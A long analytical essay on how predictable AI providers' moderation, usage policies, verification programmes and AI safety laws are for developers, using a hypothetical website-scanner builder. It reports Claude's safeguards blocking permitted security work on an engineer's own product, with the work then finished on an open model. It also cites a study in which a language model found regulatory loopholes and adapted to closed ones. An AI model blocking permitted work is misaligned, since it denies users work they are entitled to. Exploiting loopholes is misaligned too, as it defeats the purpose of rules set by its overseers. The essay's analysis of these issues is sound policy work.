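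A score that rewards real safeguards can therefore remain much more reliable after publication than one that rewards a weak proxy. Perdomo's guarantee covers forecasts that change outcomes but not forecasts that change the cases themselves, so the provider has to keep testing its scores on recent submissions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that people sometimes make predictions to influence events, so accuracy can conflict with the desired result. A provider that persuades every developer to add ownership checks should welcome the change, even if it makes last year's forecasts obsolete.

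### Do reviewers agree often enough to forecast?

If equally careful reviewers split evenly over a scanner and the provider assigns one at random, the best honest forecast is 50%, however much data the provider has. The outcome is then as uncertain as a coin toss, which nobody can predict with a Brier score better than 0.25 on average.

The provider can make the outcome more predictable by having several reviewers vote. If each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of allowing a particular tool, a majority vote of five will allow it about 84% of the time. The provider can also make the rule clearer, and two studies with AI judges tested how much this helps.

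Two Reddit employees wrote *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, the Reddit study that found less ambiguity under longer rules. They gave a language model the text of a post, the applicable rules, earlier decisions and a proposed decision to remove or approve. The model had to explain its reasoning, cite a rule, and check whether the rules could also justify the opposite decision. It then classified the proposed decision as clearly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible.

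This produces two measures. The "defensibility index" is the share of decisions that the rules could plausibly support. The "ambiguity index" is the share for which the rules could also support the opposite decision. A borderline decision typically counts towards both.

In a sample of 26,902 decisions from 398 communities, 92.3% were defensible and 18.3% were ambiguous. When the moderation program under study approved something that human moderators had removed, the auditing model rated the approval defensible about 80% of the time. Many apparent errors therefore arose because the moderators had relied on context or customs that weren't in the written rules. Someone forecasting the moderators' behaviour would need to know those customs as well as the rules.

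In the r/AskReddit experiment, which covered 37,286 decisions, fuller rules cut the ambiguous share from 18.2% to 7.4% but raised the defensible share only from 97.4% to 98.1%. The fuller rules mostly removed support for the alternative decision. The effect was largest for removals, where brief descriptions and examples alone cut ambiguity from 32.0% to 10.2%.

As a rough calculation, if every ambiguous decision were a coin toss and every other decision were perfectly predictable, a forecaster's best possible Brier score would improve from 0.046 under the headings to 0.019 under the full rules.

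However, the study measured an AI auditor's ratings of the rules, not how often moderators disagreed. The only direct check with people used 30 cases and 121 respondents, whose ratings had a fairly strong rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's. The auditor could also be inconsistent. When the researchers ran 100 contested cases a thousand times each with little randomness, 44 were each rated indefensible in between 10% and 90% of runs.

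The study also tested ways of measuring the model's confidence. Ordinary confidence in the final answer stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 whether or not the model agreed with human moderators, so it would be useless as a forecast. A score based on the probabilities the model assigned to key words in its reasoning did much better, with a calibration error of about four to six percentage points on new data. But the researchers calibrated that score against the same auditor's verdicts, so it predicts what the auditor will conclude. A provider would still need to compare it with independent human judgments.

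Reddit's researchers defend ambiguity as "a deliberate design feature" that lets moderators handle new situations, and they warn that overly specific policies can create loopholes. But when they tested their system with decisions that had false justifications, vague rules made bad arguments hard to tell from good ones. Rules about subjective qualities of content accounted for 74.4% of the decisions the system failed to catch, compared with 50.0% of those it caught.

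### Rewriting the rule or fixing how to read it

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* adapted 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, and asked five openly available language models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two, one about equality and fair treatment and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85%.

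One dissent among five judges is a fairly mild disagreement, so the study also used entropy, which here runs from 0 when all the judges agree to 1 when they split evenly. A four-to-one split scores 0.72 and a three-to-two split scores 0.97.

To test rewriting, the researchers had a single model judge each reply twelve times, following a different approach to legal interpretation each time. One approach read rules narrowly, for example, and another read them broadly. A second model then rewrote the five most disputed rules to reduce disagreement. The results on 5,000 new conversations included these:

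| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Average disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "Minimize overall threats to humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "Minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

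Disagreement over the other two rules also fell below 0.1. Most of the seven people who checked these rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. But the rewrite turned the torture rule from a duty into a prohibition. A strict reader could say that a pancake recipe breaks the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but the recipe clearly satisfies the new one.

The other two rewrites are harder to explain, since "prioritize actions that reduce" risks seems no more precise than "minimize" them. One model playing twelve roles may give consistent judgments for reasons that wouldn't persuade twelve people. The researchers acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended. Their results show that small wording changes can make an AI judge much more or less predictable, but a provider should check any rewritten rule with its own reviewers.

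The other remedy was to keep the rule's wording and tell all five models to interpret it in the same way. This generally reduced disagreement on the five rules tested, but the best approach varied. Many approaches helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, while only a few helped with one about benefiting humanity. Without instructions, all five models tended to read rules broadly. A provider could therefore make its decisions more predictable just by stating whether reviewers should read "harmful hacking" broadly or narrowly.

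These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the exact disagreement rates are probably out of date. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but they can't settle a question that the rule leaves open.

### Scores that companies already give out

OpenAI offers developers a moderation service that scores text and images from 0 to 1 in categories such as hate, violence and advice on illegal acts. Its documentation once warned that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities", according to a post quoted in *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) said the new scores more accurately represented the probability of a violation and would be more consistent across future models. The company's current guide describes the scores as the model's "confidence" and warns developers that custom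 policies based on them may need recalibration as the model changes.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an accuracy figure for each category, from tests run in September 2024. The figures range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, with 0.747 for advice on illegal acts. They measure how well the scores rank violating content above other content (the area under the precision-recall curve). This is useful, but it doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated, and the document gives no figures that do. If OpenAI halved every score, the ranking and the published figures would stay the same, but content correctly given a 70% chance of violating the policy would now be given 35%.

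Developers have trouble interpreting the scores. One asked on OpenAI's forum why the service had flagged an image for violence when its score was only 0.35. A reply in the thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, explained that the cut-offs are not 0.5 and that OpenAI doesn't publish them. In another thread, *New feature*, a developer complained that the scores don't protect against an account ban, since they don't cover areas such as cyber research. A reply explained that the scores exist to help developers enforce their own policies. The scanner's developer would therefore learn very little from the scores about OpenAI's view of the scanner.

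Google sorts its scores into four bands, from negligible to high, and lets developers choose which bands to block. Its guides explain the bands but don't report how often content in each one is harmful. Another service, Perspective API, has a more clearly defined target, the chance that a reader would see a comment as toxic. It is due to close at the end of 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

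Before a video can carry advertisements, YouTube asks its creator to fill in a questionnaire predicting how YouTube will rate it under the *Advertiser-friendly content guidelines*, which allow full, limited or no advertising income. YouTube then checks the video and shows the creator, on a private page, how often their ratings have matched its own. YouTube says it can typically judge a creator's accuracy after 20 videos. It relies more on accurate creators' ratings when deciding which advertisements to run, and may review the earning rights of creators who make repeated, egregious mistakes.

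This gives video makers practice and feedback, which a single probability can't provide. They can also upload a video privately and get a decision before anyone sees it. If they appeal, a human reviewer may mark the times of any violations. But YouTube doesn't let them edit the video in its editor and submit it for another review, so nobody can find the exact limit by cutting a second at a time.

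The system worked less well when the rules were vague. Tubefilter (2021) reports that early questionnaires caused creators stress because they didn't specify which swear words were acceptable or what counted as "occasional" use. Twenty videos are also a small sample, since someone who is right 80% of the time will match YouTube on 14 or fewer of them about one time in five. The record mostly measures agreement with YouTube's own decisions, so it has the same weakness as forecasts graded by the provider that made them. YouTube's help pages give no overall accuracy figure for creators or for its reviewers. YouTube does have an accredited error rate for advertising safety, but according to PPC Land's *YouTube Shorts gets its first MRC brand safety accreditation*, that covers ad placement, which concerns advertisers.

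### Making the odds useful without making them searchable

Fine-grained scores can help a determined abuser search for something that will pass. A provider can limit this in several ways, but each also disadvantages honest developers.

| Remedy | Benefit to the provider | What honest developers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse bands, such as "unlikely", "uncertain" and "likely" | Small changes to a design usually produce the same answer | Precision near their own break-even point |
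| Delayed answers | Repeated guessing becomes slow | Time, which matters most for live requests |
| Reasons without numbers | Developers learn what to fix but not how close they are | The odds they need to decide whether to invest |
| Numbers only for identified users | The provider can limit questions and notice suspicious patterns | Privacy, and access for those who can't prove who they are |

Coarse bands work well if their boundaries are close to the probabilities at which people change their decisions. Suppose "uncertain" covers everything from 25% to 75%, and half the scanners in that band have a 30% chance while half have a 70% chance. The developer who needs 40% to break even will build either kind, for an average gain of 10. With exact figures, the developer would build only the better kind and gain 15 on average, so using the band loses a third of the benefit. Tax advisers' named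 levels of confidence are also bands, but clients, accountants and officials have learned to use their boundaries.

A week's delay hardly matters to someone planning a product that will take months to build, but it would make a live filter useless, so a provider should use other remedies for live filters. Google's service, for example, returns a short code such as "safety" when it blocks a request, without a score. The code protects the filter better than a score would, but it is too general to help a security researcher correct a false positive. A more useful reason would be "we could not tell whether the site owner agreed to this test", because the obvious response is to supply real evidence of consent.

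Some people can't pass identity checks. If only established companies receive the probabilities, the opacity will hurt lone developers, who already have the fewest past decisions to learn from. Google and OpenAI already restrict some of their filtering options and classifiers to approved users, so limiting forecasts to vetted users would not be a large technical step. The provider could still give everyone else reasons and broad probability ranges.

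The provider could combine these methods for a scanner that nobody has built yet. Several reviewers would judge the design independently. Within a week, the developer would receive a band, the main reason for doubt, and the share of past cases in that band that outside reviewers found acceptable. If the provider has too few past cases to calculate that share, it should say so and omit the number.

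## What do AI companies tell developers about borderline uses?

The developer of the website scanner would start with the provider's usage policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish one, but the three companies differ a lot in how much they explain about security testing.

### Three policies on security testing

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a section on breaking into computer systems. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article for the German IT site KIberblick. The section bans eight kinds of activity, including looking for flaws in a system without its owner's permission, writing malware, and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic until it stops working. It exempts legal security research, testing and tool development if the user owns or operates the system or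 has the owner's authorisation. It also exempts legal work under a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws.

This comes close to a safe harbour. The scanner fits the exemption if every customer owns the site it tests, and the developer can work that out without asking anyone. The exemption is less clear for a firm that wants to flood its own website with traffic to test it. The firm appears to be exempt, but Anthropic's separate page on vetted security work prohibits denial-of-service attacks for all approved users. Anthropic may mean only attacks on other people, but neither page makes this clear.

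OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover the subject briefly. They forbid customers to destroy, compromise or break into "another's system or property", including "malicious or abusive cyber activity". The word "another's" suggests that developers may test their own systems. Read literally, though, the rule forbids a scanner that breaks into a customer's site at the customer's request, because the site is another's system and the policy doesn't mention permission. A sensible reviewer would probably still allow it. OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't explain whether that means tests of its own models or of anybody's systems.

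Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content that facilitates malware, phishing or disruption of other people's services. It doesn't mention security testing, but the ban could cover some of the code a scanner runs. Google says it may make exceptions for reasons such as education or science, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
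|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy names | Eight banned activities | Breaching another's system, "unsolicited safety testing" | Malware, phishing, disruption of services |
| Testing with the owner's permission | Exempt | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Examples of permitted security work | Own systems, authorised tests, bug bounties | None | None |
| Left to judgement | Harmful techniques used on one's own systems | What counts as abusive, and whether consent matters | Nearly everything, including when to make an exception |
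| Route to an exception | Application to a verification programme | Case-by-case approval for specific partners | Google's discretion |

None of the three policies attaches odds to anything.

The same document gives much more detail about using OpenAI's models to train competing ones than about security testing. It lists forbidden contributions, such as labels, rankings and training tasks, and activities that remain allowed, including software development and benchmarking. OpenAI says the rule exists because a copied model would gain the original's capabilities without its safeguards. The rule also protects OpenAI's business, which may help explain why it is so much more detailed.

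OpenAI once gave developers more individual answers too. According to the policy's changelog, in 2021 the company added "detailed case-by-case requirements" and listed uses it almost always approved. By 2022 developers were submitting their applications for review. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring them to wait for approval. Two weeks later, and three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register and said it would monitor for violations instead. The company presumably couldn't have reviewed by hand every product built since then, but the change meant that developers with a borderline idea would find out whether OpenAI allowed it only after they had built it.

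### When a filter blocks what the policy allows

A developer who has read Anthropic's policy correctly can still run into its filters. The policy states that real-time safeguards may block some replies and that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Without that statement, an honest developer might take the first refusal as a warning that the account was in danger.

A software engineer describes such a block in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (19 November 2026). The engineer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer was responsible for. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer finished it with GLM 5.3, an open model hosted in the EU, which confirmed the flaw, helped to fix it and checked the repair. The engineer also complains that Claude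 had earlier refused to help find out whether published exploits for common software would work against the company's own services.

Cornelißen points out that this is one person's experience and that the post doesn't identify the Claude model involved. The post received more than 500 points on the discussion site Hacker News, so the complaint was evidently familiar to some readers. Cornelißen attributes the problem to the technology, since the policy plainly allows the work. A filter can only detect whether a request resembles an attack, not who owns the project.

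Asking for proof of ownership, such as a code placed on the website, would solve only part of this. It doesn't work for source code, because anyone can download a popular open-source program, call it "my project" and ask for its flaws. They could then use the answer against anyone else who runs the program.

Anthropic's guidance on this task has also changed. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed "finding vulnerabilities in your own source code" among the things anyone could do with the ordinary models. By 2 December, the later version's list included reviewing code, patching known issues and sorting through security alerts, but not finding vulnerabilities. An editor may simply have shortened the sentence, but a developer who had relied on the first list would now have to guess whether the limit had moved.

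A block can also affect later requests in the same conversation. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that security researchers kept getting the same error when they tried to resume their work. If a filter had flagged something earlier in a conversation, it could reject even a simple follow-up, and the researcher had to start over.

Anthropic tells approved security professionals to expect some mistaken blocks while it works to reduce false positives, but its page gives no rate. A single overall rate could also be misleading. Suppose a provider receives a million legitimate requests a day, of which 10,000 concern security, and its filter wrongly blocks 1,000 of those. The false-positive rate is 0.1% across all legitimate requests but 10% for security work. If each security request has an independent 10% chance of being blocked, someone who sends twenty in an afternoon has an 88% chance of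 being blocked at least once. A provider could therefore accurately report a rate of 0.1% while most of its security customers lost work every day. Those customers need the error rate for their own kind of request, which the provider can measure by having people review a random sample of blocks.

Developers also lack clear guidance on what they may do after a mistaken block. The obvious response is to reword the request, and Cornelißen advises describing the project and its defensive purpose instead of just asking the model to find flaws. Yet all three companies forbid users to get around their safeguards. Anthropic's ban covers users who "intentionally bypass" a restriction, for example by jailbreaking, but none of the policies specifies whether an honest second attempt counts. One added sentence could exempt users who truthfully add context, without giving attackers anything to exploit.

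### Fear of losing a whole Google account

In late November 2026, many developers became afraid to use Antigravity, Google's coding tool in which AI agents write and run software. The event that alarmed them had nothing to do with AI, but the tool's rules had been confusing people for months.

Google had earlier cut off customers who used their Antigravity login with OpenClaw, an outside agent program. According to VentureBeat, Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, said that "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service, but acknowledged that some of the users hadn't known they were breaking the terms and promised them a way to regain access. The terms prohibited using third-party software to access the service. Developers couldn't tell how broadly this applied, since many ordinary programs can start another program.

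One developer was building a free code editor extension that would launch Google's official, unmodified Antigravity program, and asked whether this was allowed in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI … an acceptable use?* Another user replied that it was fine. A second developer with a similar tool then asked whether there was an official answer anyone could rely on, adding, "I would rather ask than guess". The reply was to read the terms, which were "pretty clear". The title of another thread, *WARNING*, is a complaint that one of Google's own models recommended the tool that led to a ban. A user in that thread described working "in literal fear of being banned".

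On 28 November a developer called Noah posted a screenshot of a disabled Google account. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that millions of people saw it. Noah said that Antigravity had required him to verify his identity and that he was banned while trying to do so. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email because of a subscription to Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Steve Ruiz, founder of the drawing tool tldraw, wrote that he was "actually terrified" of using his subscription. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, complained that Google could ban an account without warning or due process.

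*Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) quotes a developer, Morgan Linton, who had a more specific worry. People banned by Google might lose the email address they rely on in the rest of their life, whereas a ban from a rival's coding tool would only take away that tool. Linton decided to hold off until Google had resolved the matter.

Google restored the account within a day. Noah then explained that activating a gifted trial after not using the account for a while had set off automated fraud checks. Mohan confirmed this. On 30 November Google said publicly that the suspension was "a mistake on our part" and unrelated to AI use. It added that its standard approach to people who misuse Antigravity or Gemini was to warn them first and then disable only that service. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised that more people would be able to unlock their accounts by text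 message.

The next day Google rewrote Antigravity's terms. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) includes both the old and new wording. Under the old terms, Google could suspend or terminate a violator's "Antigravity and/or Gemini CLI accounts" (Gemini CLI is a related tool). Under the new ones, Google limits the penalty to Antigravity, offers an appeal, and promises "no impact on your broader Google account". Google also finally answered the forum's question. Copes reports that developers may run the unmodified program from inside other tools, but they still may not pass its login to other software, resell access to the underlying model or share accounts.

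Until 30 November, developers had good reason to be unsure how far a penalty might reach. The old terms named only the two coding tools, but in July 2026 the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* warned that repeated violations could lead to restrictions on a user's AI products "and/or your Google account". OpenAI's policy leaves a similar gap, since it warns of losing access "or other penalties" without naming them.

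Some invented figures show why this can matter more than the rule itself. Suppose Antigravity is worth $200 a year more to a developer than the next-best tool, and the developer sees a 5% chance that Google will find a violation. Losing the tool mid-project would cost $1,000, and losing the whole Google account would cost $100,000.

| What the developer believes | Expected loss | Worth using for $200? |
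|---|---|---|
| Penalty reaches only Antigravity | $50 | Yes |
| One chance in ten that it also reaches the whole account | $550 | No |
| The same doubt about the penalty, but a clearer rule halves the chance of a violation | $275 | No |

Limiting the penalty brings this developer back, but halving the doubt about the rule doesn't. The pattern also fits Baker, Harel and Kugler's finding that unpredictable fines deter more than predictable ones. However, the rule in their experiment forbade the act, while Google was deterring paying customers from a permitted one.

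The posts come from a few well-known developers and don't show how many people actually stopped using Gemini. Clearer AI rules wouldn't have saved Noah's account, because a fraud filter had disabled it. Sharma notes that such a mistake can still lock somebody out of everything, and that Noah had a viral post and the attention of a Google DeepMind employee, whereas most people have an appeal form. Terms for one product can't reassure people that a problem in one Google service won't spread to others. Another developer, Ed Andersen, reported that same weekend that a payment for fried chicken had frozen his Google Payments account, which stopped his advertising income and then suspended his YouTube earnings.

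### An old line that looked like a new ban

OpenAI's wording on professional advice caused a similar scare a year earlier. After the company updated its usage policies on 29 October 2025, people on social media claimed that ChatGPT would no longer answer medical or legal questions. Their claim came from a ban on providing "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's health work, replied that the claim was untrue and that the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

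The line was already in a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on 3 October 2025, before that month's update merged the policies for different products into one set. The update probably led people to read the text for the first time.

Their reading was wrong but understandable, because the line banned the "provision" of advice without making clear who was providing it. It could have meant a company selling an automated doctor or ChatGPT answering a question about a rash. The version now in force forbids "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of this kind without a professional, which makes it much clearer that the rule applies to people who supply advice to others. It also forbids them to imply that the AI holds professional credentials. But OpenAI dropped the two examples, so readers now have to know which kinds of advice require a licence.

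The changelog lists no revision between October 2025 and October 2026, so the ambiguous line apparently stayed in the policy for a year after Singhal's correction on social media. Someone who read the policy six months later without seeing that post could have made the same mistake.

### Looser limits for people who prove who they are

When an AI provider can't tell from a request whether the user is a defender or an attacker, it can ask defenders to apply for different treatment. In June 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Data Retention* page, Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters for security work, while Claude Mythos 5, the same model with those filters lifted, was restricted to trusted users.

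Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program decides who gets the looser limits. Since October it has had three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised simulated attacks, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
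| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main proof | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also professional credentials or evidence of past work | Also authority to test such systems, and tasks the tier below can't cover |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

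Unlike acoustic separation, this arrangement keeps little from the public. Anyone can read which work each tier covers and what evidence it requires. Anthropic can publish the list because most of the evidence is hard to fake. A testing firm can qualify for consideration with an accreditation from a recognised body or a recent credit in the public register of vulnerabilities for discovering a flaw. Anthropic wants links it can check itself, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The weakest item is a business registration at least a year old, which a criminal could get by registering a business and waiting. Anthropic accepts it only alongside public information about the firm's services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

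The lists look like safe harbours, but matching one "doesn't guarantee approval". The October version of the page set out the broader factors behind them, including the nature of the applicant's work, the legal environment in its country, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic gave no weights for these factors, so an applicant in a country with an unfavourable legal environment could hold every certificate on the list and still not know its chances.

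Approval settles in advance which uses a developer is allowed, but it has limits. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that one company put online, limits approval to the uses the company had described and to one organisation's account. Anthropic can narrow or revoke the approval if the company's activity goes beyond those uses. Some blocks also stay in place, including those on infrastructure for controlling hacked computers. Monitoring continues after approval, which addresses the problem of applicants who behave well only until the review is over.

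The programme requires members to let Anthropic retain their data for monitoring. An organisation that is already exempt from retention for the company's most capable models can keep that exemption for internal work. For everyone else, the requirement is a real drawback. Cornelißen points out that these conversations describe the weaknesses of a company's own products, and advises teams to consult their data protection and security staff before joining. Individuals must also show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company called Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal.

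A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. This helps someone who forgot a document more than someone whom a reviewer misjudged, because the programme's page describes no separate review of a refusal. Anthropic also keeps "sole discretion" to withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The scanner's developer would have found the programme's guidance unusually specific. The October page gave "a scanner" as an example of a product that customers use themselves, and Anthropic wasn't yet accepting applications for those. By December it was accepting some, with a target of about a week. The product must be for defensive work, and customers must not be able to direct the model or see its raw output. A scanner that launches real attacks would probably need Red Team Access, which isn't yet available for products. The developer could instead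 offer the same tests as a service, with staff running the model and sending customers a finished report. Selling either without approval would break the programme's terms, but a scanner that works within the ordinary filters doesn't need the programme.

OpenAI runs a comparable scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company reports passing the identity check and then getting the message "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this ...". Support staff said they could not escalate the case. Users in a second thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, report being stuck at the same stage, one of them after an earlier approval. At least one cancelled a ChatGPT subscription and moved to Claude.

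People rarely post on a support forum when a check succeeds, so these threads are not reliable evidence of how often OpenAI's checks fail. The message is still poor guidance, because it joins two different problems with "or". Someone whose passport photo was blurred should take another picture, and someone who is ineligible should stop trying, but both receive the same message. OpenAI could separate the two problems without revealing anything about how it detects fraud.

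### Delay, exclusion and open models

Vetting is probably worthwhile for an established security team. The team spends a few hours on paperwork and then has fewer interruptions for as long as the approval lasts. The researcher who was stuck at OpenAI said Anthropic had verified them instantly. The provider also benefits, because it can keep its public filter strict without losing the customers who understand security best.

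This arrangement works less well for someone who needs help today. Anthropic has shortened its target for the lowest tier from seven business days in early October to two days. Two days hardly matters to a firm planning next year's tests, but it is a long time if an intruder is already inside the network. An organisation can avoid the wait by applying before it has a problem. The engineer who complained in November had not planned to apply, and had asked about security only "half-seriously" after reading about hacked supermarket freezers in Estonia. People like that do much of the world's security maintenance, and few of them would think of themselves as security professionals who ought to enrol.

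Small firms face a higher barrier than large ones. An individual can't get beyond Defense Access, whatever their skill. A tester who has just gone into business alone, with no accreditation and no credited discoveries, can't qualify for Red Team Access, because the route for smaller firms requires two certified testers and a year of registration. Nobody on Anthropic's Free plan can join. Meeting these conditions is a reasonable sign of trustworthiness, and relaxing them would let in some impostors. But they also favour those who already have a reputation, and newcomers may need the tools to build one.

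Defenders who find all this too much trouble can use an open model, as the engineer did. The engineer's larger objection is that criminals can do the same, so the safeguards burden only honest users. Cornelißen makes a similar point, citing the FBI's view that attackers prefer models without such safeguards. But that preference is weak evidence against filters, because attackers would probably go elsewhere if the filters worked.

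Whether it matters that blocked users go elsewhere depends on how much better the filtered model is. If an open model can do the job equally well, as GLM 5.3 apparently could with a one-line mistake, the filter prevents no harm and drives away a customer. If only the strongest models can break into a well-defended network, the filter keeps a valuable tool from criminals, but also from defenders who leave in frustration. This is a reason to block fewer requests about common mistakes in ordinary code, where the provider's model has little advantage, and to save identity checks for work that open models can't yet do.

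## How precise are AI safety laws and company safety frameworks?

The main laws governing AI companies so far are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. All three laws are exact about which models or companies they cover, and the two American ones also set exact deadlines for reporting accidents. All three laws are much vaguer about how much danger a company may create.

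### Exact about who and when

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which the governor approved in September 2025, relies mainly on two precise thresholds. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any fine-tuning, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York has since adopted the same two thresholds, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and will enforce its law from January 2027.

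| Law | Bright lines | Open standards |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in revenue; 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if death is imminent | "Foreseeable and material risk"; "another reasonable schedule" |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same computing and revenue lines; 72 hours to report an incident; a disclosure statement on file | "Foreseeable and material risk"; "reasonable belief" |
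| AI Act (EU) | 10²⁵ operations | "Systemic risk"; "serious incident" |
| Federal Trade Commission Act (US) | None for AI | "Unfair or deceptive" practices |

The developer of the website scanner can tell at once that the RAISE Act's duties don't apply, because companies that only build on other people's models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A large developer can be equally sure of one duty under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), which bars it from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

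Revenue is a convenient measure of size, but it can miss a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet. An earlier version of New York's law would have covered that laboratory because it instead counted spending of more than $100 million on computing.

Some clauses combine a rule with a standard. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) explains that New York's 72-hour deadline depends on a "reasonable belief", so a company and an official can disagree about when the company knew enough to start counting. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule, as appropriate", according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

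The legal definitions of catastrophic risk are also only partly precise. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to deaths, injuries or other serious harm. California uses the same phrase, and counts only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A lawyer can apply those thresholds after a disaster, but they don't help a company with the decision it has to make beforehand about whether a risk is "material".

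### How a compute threshold fails

Computing power is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for risk. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give one reason why lawmakers use it anyway. Companies need to know before training whether a law covers their model. They can plan in advance how much computing power they will use, but a model's abilities can emerge unpredictably during training.

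*The governance misspecification problem* calls it "misspecification" when a rule's proxy stops serving the rule's purpose, and gives a precedent. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and officials raised the limit six times by the end of 2000, to 85,000 million. By then the limit hardly mattered, because buyers could link many cheap, unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The government kept using the measure until 2006.

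A training threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. Computing gets cheaper, so more companies cross the line with models that are no longer remarkable. Training methods also improve, so dangerous models need less computing and can fall below it. Suppose a worrying ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. In two years a company could produce the same ability with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the American line and only just above the European one. *The governance misspecification problem* reports that the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021.

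A company can also exploit a gap in a law deliberately. If a law ignored fine-tuning, a developer could stop the main training run just short of 10²⁶ operations and call the rest fine-tuning. California's definition prevents this by counting fine-tuning. The same article describes how the Soviet Union used a gap in a 1967 treaty that forbade countries to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". Its missiles entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they were never technically in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a better ban in 1979.

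AI may make such gaps easier to find. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues gave a fairly small language model goals to pursue in simulated settings governed by real past regulations. Without being told to look for loopholes, the model found about 61% of those already known. It may have read about some of them in its training data, so the figure could overstate its ability to find new ones. When the researchers closed a loophole, the model adjusted its strategy to fit the new wording. Officials can run the same search on a draft law, but once the law takes effect, it stays fixed for months or years while companies keep searching, often with newer models.

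*The governance misspecification problem* recommends writing a rule's purpose into its text, regularly reviewing whether its proxy still serves that purpose, and letting agencies update it quickly. The two American laws differ on how much agencies can update. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California's definitions change only when the legislature acts on recommendations, while New York lets regulators write rules. New York should therefore find it easier to keep its rules current, but companies there will have less assurance that the rules will stay the same.

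Even a well-maintained compute threshold shouldn't be used to decide whether a model is safe to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using it only as a first filter, to choose which models to examine more closely. A rough proxy is tolerable for that purpose because a harmless model above the threshold faces only some extra scrutiny, though missing a dangerous model below it is a more serious mistake.

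### Who decides what a vague duty means?

An open standard is less likely than a numerical threshold to become outdated as AI develops. For example, "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, regardless of how much computing was used to produce the model. The usual objection is that an open standard leaves the regulated company to judge its own compliance, at least until someone else intervenes.

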